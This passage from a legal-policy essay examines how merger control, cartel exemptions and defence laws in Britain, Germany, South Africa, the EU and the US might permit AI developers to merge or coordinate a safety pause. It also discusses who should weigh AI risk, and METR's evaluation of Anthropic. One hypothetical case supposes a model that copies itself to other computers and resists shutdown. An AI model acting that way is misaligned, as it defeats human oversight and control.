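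Another limit could matter a lot for AI. According to the draft, member states normally cannot add stricter rules where EU legislation already regulates a public interest comprehensively. The EU's AI Act sets safety and security duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Cobalt could argue that these duties are comprehensive, so no government may demand more as a condition of approving a merger. The government would reply that national security remains its own responsibility.

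The European Commission has seldom used Article 21 against a member state. According to the draft, it has made five final decisions since 1999 that found a violation, and two that approved measures governments had notified. In 2022 the Commission used the article to make Hungary drop its opposition to an Austrian insurer's purchase of AEGON's businesses in the region. Freshfields report that governments commonly don't notify the measures they take when screening foreign investment. A member state that imposed conditions on Cobalt might therefore get no response from the Commission, although the new guidelines suggest this is becoming less likely.

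### Case 3: Four developers agree to pause

An outside tester finds that a new model can copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. The model's developer and three competitors agree not to train a more capable model for six months.

None of the merger powers applies, because the four developers remain separate companies and nobody acquires control of anything. For the same reason, the National Security and Investment Act and Article 21(4) do not cover the agreement. Merging would bring the developers within merger control, but it would permanently end all competition among them for the sake of a six-month pause.

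German ministers have not been able to permit such agreements since 2005. In Britain, the minister could make an exclusion order under Schedule 3 of the Competition Act 1998, since a model that resists shutdown should easily count as an exceptional and compelling reason. The minister could copy the structure of the first grocery order by letting the developers delay training and share test results but not discuss prices, and by requiring them to register the agreement. The order could expire after six months. It could also cover the days before the minister signed it, which would matter if the developers had already stopped training by then.

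This case would probably succeed under British law. The outcome would depend mainly on whether the minister wanted to make the order, though a customer could ask a court to review that order.

South Africa's trade and industry minister could issue a block exemption after consulting the Competition Commission. The exemption has to cover a category of agreements, so the minister might define it as agreements to limit AI training temporarily after a failed safety test. This could work, but it would protect developers only against South African competition law. That would be a small part of their legal risk if they trained their models in America and earned most of their income outside South Africa.

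The United States matters most, because many of the leading developers are based there and customers can sue for triple damages. A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act would have to pass three steps:

1. The president would have to find a direct threat to national defence or to the programmes that prepare for it. A model that could spread through military networks might be one.
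2. The agreement would have to help meet defence needs. Shipping companies do this by providing ships. The developers would have to argue that holding back a product also helps, which is a less natural reading.
3. The Justice Department would have to review the agreement before the developers gained any protection.

The review could also take too long. After the failed test, each developer would have to decide on its own whether to stop, or risk a lawsuit by agreeing with the others before approval came through. At present, the agreement would probably fail before the review, at the president's finding, because the Trump administration has dismissed the companies' request for antitrust relief as "moat-digging". Another president could decide differently under the same law. The Banks–Schiff bill would have avoided the wait for approval, but it is not in force.

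### Why one country's permission is not enough

If all three governments agreed to help the four developers, the British order would lift only the British ban on anticompetitive agreements, and the South African exemption would lift only the South African ban. The American defence would not cover claims under foreign law, according to the OECD note.

The developers would still face the EU's cartel ban, which applies to agreements that may affect trade between member states, as Ellger explains in *Competition Law (Relationship between European and National Law)* (2012). The pause would almost certainly be such an agreement. The European Commission could investigate, and under *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), national competition authorities and courts apply the ban too. A customer in the Netherlands could therefore sue even if the Commission had decided not to act. No minister in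 any member state could give the developers permission, so they would have to rely on the general exception for agreements that benefit consumers.

Private claims would also have been a problem if Britain alone had permitted the pause. The exclusion order would probably not have stopped a lawsuit like the one that ChatGPT and Claude subscribers filed in California in September. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that British law and policy allowed what they had done. The US Supreme Court let the American claims go ahead because British law had not required the reinsurers to act that way, so they could have obeyed both countries' laws.

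This suggests that an order to pause would protect the developers better abroad than permission to pause. If British law had required the reinsurers to do what American law prohibited, they would have had a much stronger argument. EU law also leaves some room for national safety laws. In the preamble to its regulation, the Council of the European Union accepts that member states may pass laws to protect other legitimate interests, if those laws are compatible with EU law. A German law that required every developer to stop certain kinds of training would have a better chance under this principle than German permission for four developers to agree to stop.

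The same problem affects mergers. The British minister could clear Alder's merger with Birch, but the European Commission or an American court could still stop it. Lloyds and HBOS were in a much easier position because both were British banks and their merger threatened competition mainly in Britain.

Stopping a merger requires less cooperation. If Britain refused to let Cobalt buy Fern, Cobalt might abandon the purchase everywhere, because it could hardly keep the weights from its British staff and customers while using them in the rest of the world. A country with a small market has less influence. If South Africa objected, Cobalt could offer to stop selling Fern's models there and complete the purchase elsewhere. That would do little to protect South Africans from a stolen model.

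The four developers could not divide their pause by country in this way. A company can delay a model's release in one market, but it trains the model once for all of them. So the developers would need protection, or at least good reason to expect no challenge, in every important market at the same time.

### Likely results

| Case | Legal system | Step that decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
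| Alder and Birch merge | Germany | The European Commission has jurisdiction over large cross-border mergers | Fails; a smaller merger could reach the minister but would struggle to prove a safety benefit |
| Alder and Birch merge | Britain | Parliament's approval of a new public-interest ground | Could succeed |
| Alder and Birch merge | South Africa | Whether AI safety fits the sector-or-region ground | Doubtful |
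| Cobalt buys Fern | Germany | Section 42 cannot stop a merger | No power to act under merger control |
| Cobalt buys Fern | Britain | A probable risk to national security | The government could impose safety conditions or block the purchase |
| Cobalt buys Fern | South Africa | A substantial effect on an industrial sector | Conditions possible but untested |
| Cobalt buys Fern | EU member state, after clearance in Brussels | A serious threat to public security under Article 21(4) | Conditions easier to defend than a ban |
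| Four developers pause | Britain | The minister's exclusion order | Could succeed, but only under British law |
| Four developers pause | South Africa | The minister's block exemption | Could succeed, but only under South African law |
| Four developers pause | United States | The president's finding and the Justice Department's review | Possible in law, unlikely under the present administration |

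## Who should decide that AI risk outweighs competition, and on what evidence?

In the three invented cases, the result often depended on what one official believed about the danger. A British minister who found the reasons compelling enough could permit a coordinated pause, and an American president could refuse to make the finding that every other step required. Whoever decides has to compare a loss of competition with a reduction in danger, and few people are qualified to judge both.

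### What a competition authority can assess

Under the OECD note's test for dividing the work, a competition authority can assess a security concern that can be expressed as an effect on competition, such as fewer suppliers, higher barriers to new companies or less innovation. For example, if two companies that make AI software for running power grids wanted to merge, the authority could examine whether grid operators would come to depend on one supplier, and whether its software would become less reliable without a competitor.

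According to the OECD, competition authorities should not judge claims that rest on intelligence, geopolitical forecasts or a preference for domestic owners. Better evidence would not change this, because weighing security against economic efficiency is a political choice, and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for it. Governments or specialised bodies should make these judgments.

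Under this division, the government rather than the competition authority would judge much of the danger from AI, though not always for the reasons the OECD gives. Competition economists can't determine whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, for example, but that question is scientific rather than geopolitical. A coordinated pause raises questions for both bodies. If several developers delayed their next models by six months, the competition authority could estimate what customers would lose, but someone else would have to estimate how much safer the delay would make everybody.

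Competition authorities may need facts from defence or security departments. The OECD wants them to use those facts without making the political judgement themselves, but accepts that the two can be hard to separate in practice.

BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, doubts that competition authorities can stay consistent once they take security advice. It points to the Federal Trade Commission, which sued in January 2022 to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Aerojet Rocketdyne, the last independent American supplier of missile propulsion systems, but let another defence company, L3Harris, buy it in July 2023. By then the Department of Defense reportedly wanted more missile production because the war in Ukraine had reduced its stocks. The example is weaker than BIAC suggests, because Lockheed is a major missile maker and could have withheld engines from its competitors, which was less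 of a concern with L3Harris. Still, an authority could plausibly give AI developers a different answer each time the security services changed their minds.

### Minister, competition authority or court

In *Revisiting the Role of the Public Interest in Merger Control*, Reader (2015) names three problems with choosing who decides: competence, democratic legitimacy and capture, where private interests come to steer official decisions. Of the 75 merger regimes in Reader's sample, 66 gave the public interest some role, but they differed on who should apply it.

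| Who decides on the public interest | Regimes | Of these, independent of government |
|---|---|---|
| Competition authority | 21 | 13 |
| Politician | 21 | 0 |
| Sector regulator | 9 | 6 |
| More than one of these | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 66 | 25 |

These counts are more than ten years old and cover only mergers. Still, they suggest that giving the decision to a competition authority does not necessarily keep politicians out of it.

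The main argument for letting a minister decide is accountability. A government that lets AI developers stop competing makes some people worse off to protect others, and voters can remove it if they disagree. Ministers can also see secret intelligence, consult other departments and act within days, as the British government did for supermarkets in 2020. But they can also be slow. In 2022 the Taiwanese company GlobalWafers failed to buy Siltronic, a German maker of silicon wafers for chips, because Germany's economics ministry had not finished its security review by the deal's deadline, although the Bundeskartellamt had already cleared the purchase.

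The main objection to letting ministers decide is that they can be lobbied. A company has to persuade only one person, who may want the industry's support at the next election or, as critics suspected after the E.ON decision, a later job in the industry. AI companies already face suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

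Ministers and presidents are also inconsistent. In January 2025 President Biden prohibited the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel after a national-security review. In June President Trump allowed the purchase, on conditions that included $14 billion of new investment and a "golden share", which lets the government veto some of the company's decisions. BIAC points out that nobody had published a credible security analysis to explain the prohibition. AI developers might hesitate to rely on a permission that the next president could withdraw even if the danger had not changed.

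A competition authority is harder to lobby, because a group of officials usually decides and must follow published methods. Its staff also know how companies can use a good cause to disguise a cartel. The Australian authority's fuel decision in 2026 showed that an authority can act within days.

However, competition officials know little about dangerous AI capabilities, and Reader warns that specialists tend to give too much weight to what they know best. An official who can estimate customers' losses but not the danger may treat the danger as zero. These officials also weren't elected to decide how much risk the public should accept.

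Judges are better protected from lobbying than either ministers or officials. They hear both sides, give reasons and follow precedent, which is partly why Budzinski and Stöhr want a court to make Germany's public-interest decisions. American courts already decide whether agreements between competitors are lawful, and some people think that is enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow down AI needs special protection, and one of the answers it offered them was that existing antitrust principles can already identify genuine, narrow safety cooperation.

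But judges doubt they can assess this kind of danger. When LetterOne challenged the British government's order to sell its broadband business, the High Court described the assessment behind it as a "predictive exercise about future risk" that called for "a high degree of judicial restraint".

American judges avoided a similar question in a case against the chip company Qualcomm. The Federal Trade Commission sued Qualcomm in 2017 over how it licensed its patents and supplied its chips. The Justice Department, supported by the defence and energy departments, warned that weakening the company could harm national security. In 2020 an appeal court ruled for Qualcomm on ordinary antitrust grounds, without relying on the security argument. A court ruling on a coordinated pause could hardly avoid assessing the danger, because the danger would be the whole justification. The Qualcomm case also took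 three years, which would be far too long for a decision about a six-month delay.

An elected minister seems the best person to make the final decision, because how much danger people should accept is not a technical question. But a minister under pressure to reach a particular decision is also under pressure to find evidence for it, so someone else should establish the facts.

### A break-even calculation

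The following example uses invented figures to show why the evidence matters so much. Suppose that a six-month delay to new AI models would cost consumers $20 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The delay is worth its cost if:

reduction in risk × $10 trillion > $20 billion

A delay breaks even if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by $20 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. A cut from 1% to 0.7% would make the delay worth it, but a cut from 1% to 0.9% would not.

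Estimates of AI risk differ by far more than 0.2 percentage points. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. Suppose the two groups disagreed by just as much about the probability of the catastrophe in this example, which is much less severe than extinction, and that the delay would remove a tenth of the risk.

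| Estimated risk without the delay | Reduction in risk | Expected benefit | Worth $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.038 percentage points | $3.8 billion | No |
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | $20 billion | Break-even |
| 3% | 0.3 percentage points | $30 billion | Yes |

The delay is the same in every row, so a minister can justify permitting it with the AI experts' estimates or refusing it with the superforecasters', and the arithmetic will be correct either way. The assumption that the delay removes a tenth of the risk is just as uncertain, and a delay could even increase the risk.

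Legislators could avoid some of this by tying permission to a test. For example, developers could have the right to pause together once an independent tester found that a model could copy itself to other computers. Everyone would know the rule in advance, and nobody would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe during an emergency. Legislators would still have to decide how alarming a result must be to justify a pause, but they could do so more calmly. They would also have to trust the tests, and a result close to the threshold might be hard to interpret.

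An independent expert opinion would make it harder for a minister to pick a convenient number, even if the expert didn't produce a single correct estimate. In the E.ON case, the Monopolies Commission helped by finding the weak point in the company's argument, not by calculating the probability of a gas shortage. An AI adviser could similarly ask why a six-month delay would make a model safer, what researchers would do in that time, and whether developers outside the agreement would catch up.

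The law could also require ministers to publish their reasons. If a minister had to state how much a permission was expected to reduce risk, critics could test the figure and later ministers would have to explain why they used a different one. Without such a duty, a government can intervene with very little explanation. When Hungary opposed the AEGON purchase, it said only that the deal violated its national security interest. It never showed why an Austrian owner would be more dangerous than the existing Dutch one.

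### Who could give expert advice on AI?

Government AI security institutes are obvious candidates to make this decision. Their staff test models for dangerous capabilities, and governments can trust them with classified information. In 2024 the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but the agreements were voluntary and gave the institutes no power to demand evidence from a company that refused.

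These institutes also belong to the governments they would advise, unlike Germany's Monopolies Commission, so a minister who wanted a particular answer could put pressure on them. Government experts can be wrong about security, too. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American officials argued that breaking up the telephone company AT&T would endanger national security, and a task force from several departments recommended dropping the antitrust case against it. The Justice Department continued the case, and a 1982 settlement split the company. According to the OECD note, later evidence indicates that the breakup did not weaken national security.

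Outside evaluators are more independent of the government but depend more on the companies. METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent much of autumn 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

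METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure gave 1.9, and other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. If a law had allowed a coordinated pause once progress doubled in speed, lawyers arguing for and against a pause could both have cited this study.

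The public also saw only part of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, particularly if the speed of progress is itself the danger, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its lead. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, but readers cannot check most of the basis for those conclusions. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

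Access of this kind is still very valuable. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and later gave METR a fuller, private version. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was just below double, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher.

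METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An adviser who had seen only the public version would have found it much harder to reach this view.

An official adviser would need stronger rights than METR had. The law could require companies to hand over evidence, entitle the minister to the adviser's complete opinion, and let someone other than the company decide what to remove before publication. The adviser would also need access to every developer that wanted to join a pause. METR worked inside one company, and when it included models from all developers in its main measure, the estimated speed-up was only 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for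 the difference, and an adviser with access to the other companies' records would be more likely to find out which was right.

### Would the usual safeguards work for AI?

BIAC wants any security override to have named grounds, published reasons and independent court review, and permitted cooperation to have time limits. The British procedure in the Lloyds case included another safeguard, an independent competition finding. These safeguards are all useful, but AI would make each harder to apply.

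#### A competition finding before the decision

If a competition authority reports before the minister decides, the public can see what the minister is giving up. For an AI pause, the authority would have to estimate what customers would lose by waiting for products that do not exist yet. That depends on what the delayed models could do, and the developers hold nearly all the evidence about that.

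In an ordinary case, competitors help the authority correct a misleading account. If all the leading developers join a pause, few well-informed competitors are left to complain. Internal forecasts written before anyone proposed the pause would help the authority, as the companies' own documents did in the Vodacom case. Within a few weeks, the authority could probably manage only a provisional finding, which it could improve before any renewal.

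#### Named grounds

A list of permitted grounds makes it harder for a government to protect a favoured company in the name of safety, but such a list is difficult to write. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) observes that "pacing" AI, or choosing how fast it develops, has become a popular idea in Washington and San Francisco although nobody knows what it would mean in practice. A ground as broad as "pacing AI development" would allow almost anything, while a precise list of dangers, such as the one in the Banks–Schiff bill, might omit the next danger.

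Governments also tend to broaden security grounds. In March 2025, Canada added economic security to the factors it considers in national-security reviews of foreign investment. If the same happened to an AI safety ground, a government could use it to protect its country's lead in AI, which might mean speeding up development. A short list of grounds that the minister could extend with parliament's approval, as in the Lloyds case, would allow the law to cover new dangers without giving the minister complete freedom.

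#### An expiry date with renewal

A short permission is easier to justify than a long one. If the six-month delay costs $20 billion, spread evenly, one month costs about $3.3 billion. That month is worth it if it cuts the risk by just over 0.03 percentage points, perhaps by giving testers time to find out how dangerous the model is.

Renewing the permission is the weak point. Officials can usually tell when a fuel shortage is over, but a dangerous capability remains dangerous until researchers learn to control it, and the developers employ most of the people who could tell whether that has happened. The developers might want to extend the pause because it saves them money, or end it because their investors are impatient, and the government would depend on their evidence either way. The permission should therefore lapse unless an independent adviser who has seen that evidence supports an extension.

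Leicht raises a different worry, that developers might come out of a pause in a worse position than before. A government could reduce this risk by asking the companies what they will do with the extra time before it permits the pause.

#### A court that can act in time

The tribunal in the Lloyds case ruled within twelve days, so judges can be fast enough. But a fast ruling achieves little if the judges will not examine the government's evidence critically. In 2025 the British High Court reviewed an order that required Chinese-funded investors to give up FTDI, a semiconductor company. It found the government's stated reasons "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive". It upheld the order anyway, because the minister had other reasons that the order left out.

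A dispute over an AI pause could be even harder, because some of the evidence might be classified or commercially secret, and a customer who sued would probably see little of that evidence.

Judges could manage a more limited task, similar to the one the Düsseldorf court performed in the Edeka case. Without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, they could check whether the minister had obtained an independent opinion on the danger, considered the cost to customers and explained any departure from the advice. This would catch a careless or biased decision, but not a careful one based on incomplete evidence, for example because a developer had withheld the most important test result.
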